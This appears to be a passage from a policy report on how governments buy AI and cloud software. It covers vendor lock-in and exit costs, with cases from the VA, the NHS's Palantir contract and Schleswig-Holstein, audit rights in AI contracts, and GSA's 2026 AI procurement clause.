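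GAO's ruling in *Westwind Computer Products, Inc* (2021) doesn't show that the department had spent the $112 million. Westwind protested before the deadline for quotations, so the department had not yet placed the order. The public text omits both the $112 million and the department's estimate of the order's value. The figure may therefore be the gap between two prices, but it can't be checked against the ruling.

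A $112 million premium is plausible, though, since it comes to about $17 per user per month over the four and a half years the order could have lasted. Paying it would be a mistake only if moving cost less. The department said a move would take at least three years, or four while so many staff were working from home, and called it a "multi-million-dollar effort" without giving a total.

The department also seems to have based its estimate on the wrong move. Its research included reinstalling every server and changing the operating system on staff computers. Westwind replied that the department could keep Windows, because Google Workspace runs on Google's servers and is used through a browser. GAO found that the research hadn't assessed Westwind's product, and that the department's main argument for Microsoft was that it already used Microsoft, which wasn't enough to justify a brand-name order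 under the rules.

A department that wants to keep its supplier has little reason to look for a cheap way to leave. The rival supplier has more reason to look for one, and in this case its objections showed that the estimate was weak.

### Licence terms and cloud fees

Auditors have better evidence of how suppliers make leaving harder than of what this costs. GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2024) found that five of the six agencies it examined had encountered restrictive software licences. Three of them had to buy the same licences again to use the software in the cloud, and two paid extra to run one vendor's software on another company's cloud. GAO also reports that one agency had to pay a contractor to regain ownership of its own data when the contract ended. Earlier, GAO (2023) found that restrictive licences also affected costs and the choice of cloud provider at the Defense Department.

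These findings give the number of agencies but no dollar amounts, which many agencies would struggle to provide. In another review, GAO found that none of nine agencies with large technology budgets had fully worked out whether it had bought too many or too few of its most widely used licences.

NetChoice (2025) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs paid Microsoft an average of $533 million a year under one contract and $940 million a year under the next. That is a rise of 76%, but the department may have bought more software as well as paying higher prices.

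Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), investigated cloud services for public and private customers. Its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that fewer than 1% of customers change provider each year. This figure alone doesn't prove lock-in, since satisfied customers also stay. But the CMA also found barriers to switching, including egress fees (charges for moving data out), features that differ between clouds, and staff whose skills apply to only one of them. Microsoft charged Amazon and Google more for some of its software than it charged some of its own cloud customers, which made those rivals less attractive to customers who needed the software.

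The CMA calculated that British customers would overpay by about £500 million a year if these problems made prices 5% too high, a percentage used only for illustration. It also found that two practices critics often blame were not harming competition. The first was offering discounts to customers who commit to spending a certain amount, which rivals could profitably match. The second was giving away free cloud credits, the nearest thing in this market to a free AI trial, though the CMA warned that these could harm competition if they grew.

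By the time of the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to drop egress fees for British customers who switch, for at least 180 days. The CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's licences and announced that it would begin investigating Microsoft's business software in May 2026. Dropping egress fees helps customers with a lot of stored data, but it doesn't help a council retrain engineers who know only one cloud.

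### Replacing a health record system

The Department of Veterans Affairs has spent years trying to leave VistA, a patient record system that its own staff developed and its hospitals had long used. In 2018, the department gave Cerner, which Oracle later bought, a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years to replace it. The department awarded the contract without competition, largely because the Defense Department had already chosen Cerner.

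Four years later, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, estimated that the whole project would cost about $50 billion over 28 years. Unlike the contract price, this estimate includes work outside the contract and many years of running the system after installation. Anyone who judged the decision by the contract price would therefore have considered only about a fifth of the estimated cost.

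The department stopped new installations in April 2023, after serious problems at the first five hospitals. It then renegotiated the contract, replacing a five-year term with five one-year terms and adding larger penalties for poor performance. The new terms let it leave every year, but it renewed, and in late 2024 it announced that installations would resume in 2026.

The yearly right to leave probably helped the department negotiate, and officials may also have thought the new system was worth finishing. But leaving Oracle would still have cost money, because the department would have had to return five hospitals to VistA and maintain or replace VistA everywhere else.

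### The NHS and Palantir

Britain's best-known case began in March 2020, when Palantir took a £1 contract to bring together NHS data on the pandemic. A two-year contract worth about £23 million followed that December. In 2023, NHS England paid the company about another £25 million to continue the work and prepare to move it to a permanent system, the Federated Data Platform.

In November 2023, a consortium led by Palantir won NHS England's open tender for the permanent platform. The contract is usually valued at up to £330 million over seven years, though Martin Wrigley told MPs that it approached £500 million (Hansard, 2026). The platform connects data that hospitals keep in separate systems so that staff can plan operations, beds and discharges.

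The contract contains many of the terms that experts on lock-in recommend. According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, the NHS committed to only three years, with options to extend by two years, then one, then one more. The NHS can export its data at any time, and the contract covers moving data and services to another supplier. Hospitals' own record systems remain the main clinical record, so patients' records would remain if the platform were removed.

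The NHS owns what it commissions, including the common data model, a shared set of definitions that lets hospitals' data fit together, but Palantir owns Foundry, the software that runs the platform. Wrigley, who had read the contract, told a House of Commons hearing in June 2026 that the contract also gives Palantir all rights in "know-how". The NHS could therefore give a new supplier the design of a waiting-list tool, but the supplier would probably have to rebuild the tool before anyone could use it.

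Timing mattered more than ownership. Powell (2026) explains in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* that the contract's initial term ends in March 2027 and that the NHS had until December 2026 to say it would not extend. Ayub Bhayat, the official responsible for the platform, told the hearing that the original purchase took more than 15 months from business case to award. Rob Thompson, the NHS's chief digital officer, said changing a supplier takes between one and three years. If it takes three, the NHS would have had to start replacing Palantir in March 2024, the month the contract formally began.

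Ministers could therefore stop the service in March 2027, but when they came to decide, they could not realistically replace it by that date. To have a real choice, the NHS would have needed to start a tender, or at least a detailed plan, before it knew whether it was unhappy with Palantir.

In November 2026, the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir's NHS contract would continue until 2029. Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, reports that a new tender will begin in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination". Hegarty (2026), in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, a response from the campaign group Foxglove, objected that ministers could have ended the contract but gave Palantir two more years instead.

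The new timetable leaves little time to change supplier. If the tender begins in September 2027 and takes 18 months, it will finish in March 2029, just as the extension runs out, and hospitals will still have to move. The contract allows extensions until 2031, so Palantir could stay longer than Frith suggested. Frith didn't say whether the company could bid again. An independent evaluation of the platform is due to finish in 2029, too late to influence the extension or the design of the tender.

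Officials haven't published an estimate of what leaving would cost. Thompson said the main loss would be progress, because the NHS would have to stop developing the old platform while the new one caught up. "The benefits will stop as we exit," he told the hearing. That loss grows as more hospitals join. By the end of March 2026, 117 of the 134 acute hospital trusts were using the platform. NHS guidance had told trusts they "should" adopt it, although officials now say they don't have to.

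MPs and officials disagree about whether anyone else could do the work. The minister at the June hearing, Preet Kaur Gill, said that officials had looked for British companies with the capability before the tender and found none. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026), MPs said that Palantir was not the only company that could supply such software and that the government should not treat lock-in as inevitable. Wrigley argued that systems developed in Britain, including Greater Manchester's, already serve at least 30% of the population. Thompson replied that most hospitals have nothing as good as the platform. If both are right, only part of the country could leave fairly easily.

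NHS England considers its own engineers and analysts one of its protections against lock-in. But Matt Hennessy, who works for one of the NHS's regional boards, told the hearing that redundancies had removed people with these skills, and Bhayat confirmed that there would be fewer. Without them, the NHS would depend on the outgoing supplier to explain how everything works.

### Which parts of an AI system can move?

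The NHS platform mainly connects data, so it is only a partial guide to AI. The biggest difference is that an AI buyer has to migrate to new models even if it stays with its supplier, because suppliers often retire a model within a year or two and the buyer then has to test its work on the replacement. The cost of changing supplier is therefore only what it adds to the cost of that migration.

Prompts, the written instructions that tell a model what to do, are the easiest part to copy because they are plain text. Larkford could paste them into a rival's product in an afternoon, but a different model may respond to them differently. Suppose the old and new models each miss 12 urgent applications in a test of 300, but only four are the same. The scores are equal, yet the new model misses eight applications that the old one caught, and the clerks have learned to watch for the old model's mistakes.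 To find these differences, Larkford needs a set of past applications labelled with the right answers. That test set is probably the most useful thing it can own, because it works with any supplier.

A fine-tuned model is harder to move to another supplier. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on the buyer's own examples, such as 5,000 applications that clerks have already sorted. The supplier of a hosted model normally lets the customer use the fine-tuned version but keeps the model files, because handing them over would give away its main product. Larkford can repeat the training elsewhere, but only if it stored its 5,000 examples outside the supplier's system.

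Many government tools also use a search index to find relevant documents for the model to read. Software turns each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. Numbers from different companies' software aren't comparable, so a buyer that changes this software has to recalculate the whole index. Recalculating is cheap. If Larkford has 200,000 pages of housing rules and case notes at 500 tokens a page, and the calculation costs 10 cents per million tokens, the new index costs $10. Checking that it still finds the right documents takes longer. A buyer can also keep its index and change only the model that writes the answers, if the two were supplied separately.

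Agents are the hardest part to move, apart from people. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps using other software. It might open an application, look up the tenant's record, check a court date and draft a letter. Each step needs a connection and permission to use it. Open standards help because a connection built once can work with different models. One is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 and other AI companies have since adopted. The CMA noted that Amazon and Microsoft were adopting standards of this kind, and expected them to make switching easier in time. But the agent's schedules, stored memory and logs may exist only in the supplier's own tool for building agents.

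Small differences between models also add up over several steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a ten-step task without a mistake about 90% of the time. At 97% per step, that falls to about 74%. A new model that looks almost as good in a simple test could make four times as many mistakes in three of the steps without anyone noticing until the agent started failing whole tasks.

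Exporting data doesn't transfer staff habits, including those formed during the cheap offers of 2025. Staff who have learned to write clear instructions and check the answers can take those skills to another product, but not their sense of when the old tool was likely to be wrong.

AI is also reducing some of this work. Engineers at Google estimated in 2025 that a language model had halved the time needed for 39 code migrations, and the model wrote about three-quarters of the changes. But they were updating their own company's code, which had good automated tests, and few city governments have such tests. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering effort of changing cloud provider, "at least to a degree". If they do, a larger share of the remaining cost will come from contracts, security reviews and retraining.

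### Contract terms and switching laws

The main US instructions on AI lock-in are in the Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). The memo covers contracts from tenders issued on or after 30 September 2025, and older contracts renewed or extended after that date.

Under the memo, agencies should look for lock-in during demonstrations and say in the tender that they prefer offers that reduce it. Contracts must include protections where applicable, such as handing over knowledge to a successor, making data and models portable, giving the agency rights to code and models produced under the contract, and clear licensing and pricing. A footnote suggests that agencies also favour suppliers that avoid minimum spending requirements and tied sales. The usage-based terms that OpenAI and Anthropic offered agencies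 in autumn 2026 fit that advice because they have no minimum.

However, the memo doesn't cover common commercial products with AI inside them, such as a word processor that suggests text, so it leaves out many of the built-in features that cities found hardest to refuse. It also excludes national security systems, which include some of the military work that accounts for most federal AI spending. The first one-dollar offers came in August 2025, before the rules took effect.

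The memo also sets no maximum price or deadline for leaving. It tells agencies to plan the transfer of data with the supplier as soon as they decide not to extend a contract. The NHS case suggests this is too late, because an agency can't make that decision sensibly until it knows how the transfer would work. An agency could fix this by requiring a tested exit plan in the first year.

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied to cloud and other hosted services since September 2025, puts exit duties on suppliers so that a small town doesn't have to negotiate them. Suppliers can't require more than two months' notice. They then normally have 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if they can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, they can't charge for switching at all.

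These deadlines cover only the supplier's obligations. The customer still has to retrain staff and run a tender, which can take 18 months. The Act also lets suppliers withhold trade secrets, so a company would probably refuse to release a fine-tuned model, though it should have to return the customer's training examples. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing some of the rules for customised services under older contracts, which could affect large government systems because they are often customised.

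A city that uses an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained files for anyone to download, can run it on its own machines or move it between hosting companies, and no supplier can retire it. The city can also keep the files of any version it has fine-tuned. But it has to pay for computers, install security updates and decide when the model is out of date, or hire a company to do all this and depend on that company instead. Under M-25-22, agencies can favour open-source licences, but they must also use American AI as much as possible, which narrows their choice.

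Keeping a second supplier is the most direct protection, but only if that supplier handles some of the work. The CMA found that even large companies that use several clouds spend most of their money with one. Larkford could send one application in 20, about 200 a month, to a rival model and have a clerk compare the results. The city would pay for an extra connection and some staff time, but it would have current evidence of how well the rival performs, and its main supplier would know that the city could leave.

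### Governments that have left

Few governments have published what an exit cost them. When MPs asked in June 2026 whether the NHS could leave Palantir, Gill replied that the housing ministry and the Homes for Ukraine scheme, which matched refugees with British hosts, had both recently ended contracts with the company. The ministry runs the scheme, so these may be the same exit. The case still matters because Palantir supplied that system free of charge at first, and this vendor-led start didn't prevent the government from leaving. Gill didn't say what the move cost or how long it took, and the system was much smaller than the NHS platform.

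In 2024, the German state of Schleswig-Holstein decided to move about 30,000 government workers from Microsoft Office to LibreOffice, which is free and open-source. It also moved more than 40,000 email accounts off Microsoft's software in about six months, finishing in October 2025. The state's digital ministry expected to spend €9 million on the changeover in 2026 and save more than €15 million in licence fees that year.

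That is about €300 spent and €500 saved per worker. The figures come from the ministry that championed the move, and they exclude earlier spending and the time staff lost learning new programs. Even if those hidden costs were twice the published ones, the state would recover the money in less than two years.

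## Do audit clauses give governments real access?

A government needs to know how well an AI system works before it can decide whether to keep the supplier. The supplier usually holds most of that information, so governments ask for an audit clause. Clauses with similar wording can grant very different access. One city may get only documents, while another can run its own cases through the system and publish the results.

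### What each kind of access can reveal

Researchers usually classify access by what an investigator can examine. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), white-box access means having the trained model and its training data. Grey-box access covers the logs, the instructions given to the model and the documents it searches, but not the model itself. Black-box access covers only the model's inputs and outputs. An organisation that uses another company's model typically has grey-box access, but Larkford may have less, because the supplier of a hosted tool often keeps the logs and instructions too.

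Other researchers define the same terms differently. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), grey-box access includes some of the model's internal calculations and the ability to fine-tune it. A contract that promised "grey-box access" would therefore invite a dispute over what the term covers, so it is safer to list each kind of access.

Documents are the easiest to get. A test report might show that Larkford's supplier tried its sorting tool only on letters in English, or never measured how many urgent cases it missed. But the city has to trust the report, and a tool that did well in another city may do badly in Larkford.

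Logs record what the tool did with each application and, if the supplier set them up properly, which version of the model it used. They could show that the share of cases marked urgent fell on the day of an update. But they don't show which decisions were wrong, so someone has to reread the files. Suppose 400 of Larkford's 4,000 monthly applications are urgent and the tool wrongly marks 2% of them, or eight cases, as routine. A clerk who spends perhaps 50 hours rereading 200 of the roughly 3,600 files marked routine, chosen at random, will find none of the eight almost two times in three. If the tool missed 6% of urgent cases, the clerk would still find none about a quarter of the time.

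The right to run tests is far more efficient. If the city gives the tool 200 applications it already knows are urgent, it should see about four misses at the 2% rate and 12 at the 6% rate. It can also submit the same application in English and Spanish and compare the labels. Both tests need only black-box access. But a test finds only the problems someone thought to look for. *Expanding External Access* points out that no sample can efficiently cover everything a user might type. It also notes that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. Backdoors are a greater concern for a defence ministry than for a housing department.

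Training data and model internals can help explain why a system fails. Larkford might learn that the tool copied the habits of clerks elsewhere who had treated one neighbourhood's applications as routine. An expert can check every step of a simple scoring formula and find arithmetic mistakes. A city would learn little by inspecting the billions of internal numbers in a large language model, but would probably learn more from the examples the supplier used to adapt it. The city could not tell from either that its clerks have stopped reading the files the tool marks as routine.

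Cities are unlikely to get the model itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which examines outside checks on the leading AI companies, reported that developers decided what access specialist evaluators got, and that it was often only black-box access. Access to source code, training data and companies' own test results was very limited.

A right to bring in outside auditors adds expertise and independence but doesn't give governments more access. An auditor who receives only documents will miss whatever they omit. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F* (2026), a purchasing guide for police, courts and prisons, recommends audit rights for independent experts only in contracts for substantial-risk systems. It also asks for independent validation of the vendor's performance claims. Limiting audit rights to riskier systems makes sense, because a proper audit of a cheap scheduling tool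 could cost more than the tool.

### What buyers have written into contracts

Three published texts show how much the terms vary. The first is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), whose blank annexes Sanchez-Graells criticised. The second is the California Department of Technology's *State Model Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025), a set of add-on terms for state contracts. The third is a signed contract, the *Govstream Service Agreement* (2026), under which the City of Everett in Washington State is paying up to $460,000 over two years for software from Govstream.ai. The table covers only the AI terms of the California and Everett texts.

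| What the buyer gets | EU high-risk clauses | California | Everett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Technical documentation and all information needed to show compliance | Measures of data and output quality | Any relevant documents, plus evidence on bias |
| Logs | Supplier keeps them and hands them over at the end; live access is optional | Security logs, free of charge | Records kept for seven years |
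| Testing | Supplier must test in the buyer's own environment if asked | State may audit output quality at any time, with notice | Means to monitor accuracy, including missed cases |
| Training data | Supplier hands it over on request unless an annex exempts it | State may see and audit it | Explanation of the sources |
| Outside auditor | Yes | No specific term | Someone working for the city may monitor performance |
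| Cost of an audit | Buyer pays the auditor and usually the supplier's costs | No general rule | Supplier gives access at no extra cost |

The European text is the most complete on what happens during and after an audit. The supplier must give auditors access to its premises and make staff available for interviews. If the auditors find a breach, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline for fixing it, and a supplier that misses the deadline is in default. The buyer may publish the conclusions. It can audit once a calendar year, and again after a substantial modification. It must pay the supplier a reasonable fee unless the audit shows that the supplier failed in its obligations, so a small town with a tight budget may hesitate to order one.

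These are only model terms, which buyers can leave out, and the Commission calls them a working document and not its official position. The Commission also offers a light version for AI that isn't high-risk. In *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, Sanchez-Graells pointed out that the 2023 light version had no audit clause by default, so a buyer who started from it might never learn that one existed. The 2025 revision probably didn't change this, since Sanchez-Graells found that it mostly tidied up references to the EU's AI Act.

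California has the strongest audit right on paper. The state may check how good the training data is whenever it likes, as long as it warns the contractor reasonably far ahead and respects confidentiality. But a contractor that rents its model from OpenAI may be unable to honour this, because it has never seen most of that data.

Everett's terms are less ambitious and probably easier to use. They list the measurements the city must be able to take, including the false negative rate, the share of urgent cases a tool like Larkford's would miss. The city may audit "any relevant work processes, services, or documents" to check that the supplier is following the contract. But these terms don't commit the supplier to a maximum error rate. Unless another part of the contract does, Everett could measure a poor result and still have trouble proving a breach.

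Many American cities start with templates from the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies. Its *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems* asks the vendor to describe its system, including its training data, and warns that the coalition may make the answers public. The coalition also publishes a template Vendor Agreement, a legal addendum that an agency can attach to a contract. The addendum can create duties, but a vague answer on the FactSheet may not breach anything if the contract doesn't refer to the FactSheet.

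Asking for more access doesn't always help the buyer. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands about matters such as transparency can prolong negotiations or end them, and that even the strictest contract doesn't guarantee protection. For a tool like Larkford's, the right to test every new version is probably worth more than a right to training data that the supplier can't deliver.

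### What governments got when they asked

Simply asking vendors for information doesn't produce much. *Disclosure or Marketing?* scored 39 completed FactSheets with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. On training data, 22 got the lowest of three scores and ten got the middle one. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". Twenty-one FactSheets contained no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a type of measurement. When vendors did report a figure, it was often something like 90% accuracy in internal testing, which means little to a city that doesn't know what was in the test.

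The answers were voluntary and competitors might read them, so they don't show what the same vendors would hand over under a contract. The sample is also small and includes only vendors who chose to take part. Still, the coalition's review mainly checks whether a FactSheet is complete, so vendors have little reason to give better answers. The researchers advise cities to use the FactSheet to start a conversation and to rely on independent audits, pilots or tests for evaluation.

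Public records requests have gone no better. *Disclosure or Marketing?* describes an earlier study in which Brauneis and Goodman sent requests about algorithms to 42 American agencies. They found that the agencies consistently couldn't disclose basic information about their own systems, such as which data the developers had used, because they had never received it.

Trade secrecy can also shield a public agency from scrutiny. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) describes how an Idaho agency refused to disclose the formula it used to allocate benefits, saying it was a vendor's trade secret. Benefit recipients had to sue to get the formula disclosed, and experts then found basic statistical errors in it.

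The Houston school district rated teachers with scores that the software company SAS calculated from pupils' test results, and used the ratings in deciding whom to dismiss. SAS treated its method as a trade secret and wouldn't reveal it to the teachers or the district. When the teachers' union sued, the district acknowledged that it didn't check the scores itself or pay anyone else to do so, and that teachers couldn't reproduce their own scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the due process claim go to trial. The judge reasoned that if a secret algorithm was incompatible with due process, the remedy was to stop using it for such decisions, and didn't propose making SAS open its code. The district settled that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers couldn't verify.

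The Houston case shows that a buyer can respect a vendor's trade secret and still refuse to rely on the product. This only works if the buyer can do without the product, and it took the union about three years in court to bring the district to that point.

Gunshot detection is a more encouraging example, because public auditors learned a lot without seeing the algorithm. Chicago's Office of Inspector General compared police records with about 50,000 alerts from ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire with microphones. The office reported in 2021 that it had found evidence of a gun crime after only about 9% of the alerts. New York City's comptroller did a similar review in 2024 and found that officers confirmed a shooting after 8% to 20% of alerts in the months it sampled.

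The company fairly objected that a shooting doesn't always leave evidence for officers to find, so police records can't show how many of the unconfirmed alerts were false. But a city can use the records to judge what it gets for its money, which is what a buyer needs to know. Chicago let its contract end in 2024, while New York's police renewed theirs a few months after the comptroller's report.

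### Secrets, resellers and changing models

Companies have good reasons to protect some information. Vendors told the FactSheet researchers that their prompts and fine-tuning methods were their competitive edge. One feared that anything written down for a government could "get right into your competitor's hands" through public records law. Larger companies have lawyers to mark documents as confidential, so the small firms that governments say they want to attract probably worry about this most.

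An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement can examine a supplier's files and report only the conclusions. The European clauses work roughly this way, letting the buyer publish the audit's conclusions without the files. Testing exposes even less, because a city can count the urgent cases a tool missed without revealing the vendor's method. Vendors can therefore reasonably cite trade secrecy when they object to publishing code, but it is a weak reason to refuse performance tests.

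Some software licences go further and forbid customers to publish test results. People in the industry call these DeWitt clauses, after a computer scientist whose published tests embarrassed the database company Oracle in the 1980s. Badly designed tests can mislead buyers, as vendors argue, but a vendor can reply to them in public. A ban means that each city has to repeat tests another city has already paid for. Larkford should look for such a clause before signing, particularly in the standard terms of a free trial.

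A reseller can't grant access it doesn't have. Several vendors in the FactSheet study had built their products on models such as GPT-4 and said they were unable, not unwilling, to describe the training data. The European clauses on data presuppose that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data sets. That may not be true when the supplier rents a model on ordinary commercial terms. The duty to keep logs covers only logs under the supplier's control.

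The usual remedy is a flow-down clause, which requires the contractor to place the same duty on its subcontractors. *The urban right to AI* proposes extending cities' review rights to every supplier whose work is material to the system. But a small vendor has little chance of persuading one of the largest AI companies to admit Larkford's inspectors. The vendor can hand over the parts it controls, such as its prompts, its fine-tuning examples, and the name and version of the underlying model. The city can test the finished product whoever built it, and for a sorting tool, testing covers most of what the city needs to know.

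Model changes after an audit are harder to deal with. Suppose Larkford audits its tool every January and finds that it misses 2% of urgent applications. In April the supplier switches to a new model that misses 6%. With 400 urgent applications a month, the tool would miss 16 more each month, or 144 more by the next audit.

The European right to a second audit after a substantial modification may not help. The definition covers only changes that the supplier didn't foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that affect compliance or the system's intended purpose. A supplier that planned to replace the model every quarter could argue that no single replacement is a substantial modification. Larkford would do better to require notice before each change and a week's access to the new version, so that it can rerun the 200 known cases. Repeating the test takes little work, since the city already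 has the answers.

### Who pays the auditor

A city without its own experts can hire one or rely on a certificate the supplier already has. *Disclosure or Marketing?* reports that agencies often rely on certificates and treat security certificates as a rough sign of a well-run company. No comparable certificate exists for bias or for suitability to a particular use.

Security certificates also have a weakness, because in FedRAMP's usual process the supplier hires the accredited assessor. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) reported for ProPublica that the government relies on these "independent" assessors to verify companies' security claims while the companies pay them, which creates a conflict of interest. An assessor known for failing clients may find it hard to get new ones.

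An assessment may still be accurate when the supplier pays for it, despite the conflict of interest. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, and investors still find the results useful, partly because regulators inspect the accountants and courts can hold them liable. Having suppliers pay also spares each agency from buying its own assessment. But someone needs to check the assessors, as FedRAMP's reviewers are supposed to do.

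The European clauses avoid the conflict by making the buyer pay, but then many buyers may never order an audit. Cities could share the cost. If 20 of them used the same sorting tool and an independent audit cost $100,000, each would pay $5,000. They would have to agree on what to test, and each would still need to check the tool on its own applications. The GovAI Coalition would be an obvious place to organise this. The FactSheet researchers suggest that it help members share their purchasing experiences, which would cost even less.

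### Rights that nobody uses

Most contracts don't seem to contain strong audit terms. Kim and Kesari classed 5.3% of 3,771 provisions in 215 contracts from Utah, California and Florida as transparency provisions, a category that includes reporting duties as well as audit rights. That is about 200 provisions, slightly less than one per contract, so some contracts must have none. Piggybacking can carry missing terms into other agencies' contracts. In an earlier set of more than 600 state AI contracts, more than four in five came through the same cooperative purchasing programme.

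This study counted contract terms. There seems to be no published count of how often governments use their audit rights, which would be much better evidence of whether the clauses work. GAO's finding that the agencies it studied were short of technical experts suggests that the number is low. So does the Houston school district's admission that it had never paid anyone to check the scores it was prepared to dismiss teachers over.

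From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud through its MiDAS system. Kim and Kesari put the system's false-positive rate at 93%. They note that neither the contract for MiDAS nor the one for its replacement had meaningful provisions for independent performance audits, and argue that such terms could have flagged the problem earlier. They may be right, but the agency already had the case files and lacked someone whose job was to check them. If about nine in ten accusations were wrong, a caseworker who reopened 20 of them would have found the problem within days, without an audit clause or access to the code.

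A buyer can make an audit more likely if, when writing the contract, it sets a date, decides who will run the audit and budgets for the cost. *The urban right to AI* recommends that the contract also name the office that may pause the system, so that someone can act on the results. That office shouldn't be the department that relies on the tool to manage its backlog.

Under an ordinary audit clause, the buyer has to start the audit, and the contract continues if busy officials never do. Kim and Kesari propose a rule of "no test, no renewal". A missing test would stop the renewal, which gives the supplier a reason to press the city to schedule one. But the average contract in the earlier data lasted seven years, so the rule would have little effect without shorter terms.

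## Can buyers impose safety and evaluation requirements?

A supplier can honour an audit clause without making its system any safer. A buyer that wants a safer system has to set requirements, such as passing a test or keeping a safeguard switched on, and be ready to refuse the sale. The US General Services Administration (GSA) tried to do this in 2026 by adding a clause on AI sold to American agencies, GSAR 552.239-7001, to its procurement rules. GSA published two drafts before the final text took effect on 19 October, so outsiders can compare what a very large buyer asked for with what it kept.

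### From "any lawful" use to the final text

GSA issued the first draft of its AI clause on 6 March 2026, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) connected the timing to the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic", which had refused to lift its limits on military use a week earlier. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given every agency buying through GSA roughly what the Pentagon had demanded. Contractors would have had to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose", and a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a company's own policies.

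The draft added that this didn't require a company to retrain its model. Refusals learned in training could therefore have stayed, but the draft would have overridden any filters the company put in front of the model and any bans in its terms of service. For example, a model might still have declined to help with an attack, but its developer could no longer have enforced a ban on surveillance.

Suppliers objected strongly, and GSA published a revision on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's comparison of the two drafts, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), shows that the June version limited the government's licence to the purposes in each contract and no longer required companies to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. It issued the final text at the end of September (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition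 policy for new contracts*).

| Subject | March draft | June revision | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any contract for "AI capabilities" | Language models that process government data, except those built into common commercial products | Products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, including document and productivity tools |
| Neutrality | Commercial efforts to follow "unbiased AI principles", with diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma | The same principles without that example | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective, and to acknowledge uncertainty |
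| Testing | Agency may run its own automated tests at any time and keep them secret | Government must explain a finding of non-compliance | Agency may run automated tests, and the supplier must make best efforts to provide the tools |
| Exit | Supplier pays reasonable removal costs if the agency ends the contract over neutrality | Supplier pays only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem, up to a cap | Supplier pays up to 25% of the affected order |
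| Subcontractors | Contractor answers for every company that provides the AI | Separate duties for four kinds of company | Duties apply to AI subcontractors that handle government data |

Most of these changes favoured suppliers, but the change in scope between June and October did not. The June draft exempted a language model inside a word processor. The final clause covers document and productivity tools if the language model is a material feature. That includes many of the built-in features that city employees told Johnson and colleagues they couldn't switch off. The clause doesn't cover a contractor's own internal use of AI unless the contracting officer decides otherwise.

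The final clause can also apply to sales that a vendor started. Wiley reported in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that GSA planned to add the clause to its Federal Supply Schedule on 6 November. OpenAI's one-dollar offer reached agencies as a change to the price list of an existing schedule contract, so there was no tender in which to set safety terms. A clause in the schedule contract itself applies to later orders even without a tender.

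The GSA clause still has limited reach. GSA issued it as a class deviation, an interim text like those in the FAR overhaul. Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, explains that GSA's buying offices may use such a text immediately and must use it from its effective date until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent. The contracting officer decides whether to apply it to contracts GSA has already awarded. The deviation binds GSA's own buying offices, so a department that writes its own contract doesn't have to include the clause. The Defense Department, by far the largest federal buyer of AI, writes many of its own contracts.

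### What an agency can do under the final clause

An agency may run automated assessments of the system for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the tests cover the system as the supplier has deployed and configured it for government users. This is more useful than testing the underlying model alone, because an agency's chatbot also includes standing instructions, a document search and filters, any of which can change the answers.

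The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts with a click. An agency should therefore be able to run benchmarks even if the licence forbids customers to do so, though it might still have trouble publishing the results.

Suppose a benefits agency asks its chatbot a new set of 1,000 factual questions each month. The chatbot answers 92% correctly in May and 89% in June. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 45, so the tool has probably become worse. But the agency can't easily show a breach, because the supplier promised only reasonable efforts to make the system accurate. If the supplier can document those efforts, it may have kept its promise even though accuracy fell to 89%.

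The agency's stronger power is to stop using the tool. The two drafts allowed suspension until the supplier had dealt with performance problems, while the final clause lets the government suspend use "at any time". An agency therefore doesn't have to prove that 89% is too low. The same wording would let an official suspend a tool for a bad reason, such as an answer that embarrassed the department. An agency that is locked in may not dare to use this right, whatever its reason.

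Suppliers must also tell the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that increases bias, reduces safety guardrails or makes the answers less accurate. They have to describe the change, its purpose, how they evaluated it, and any harm they found. Zava stresses that the seven days run from when the supplier identifies the problem, so the notice isn't an advance warning.

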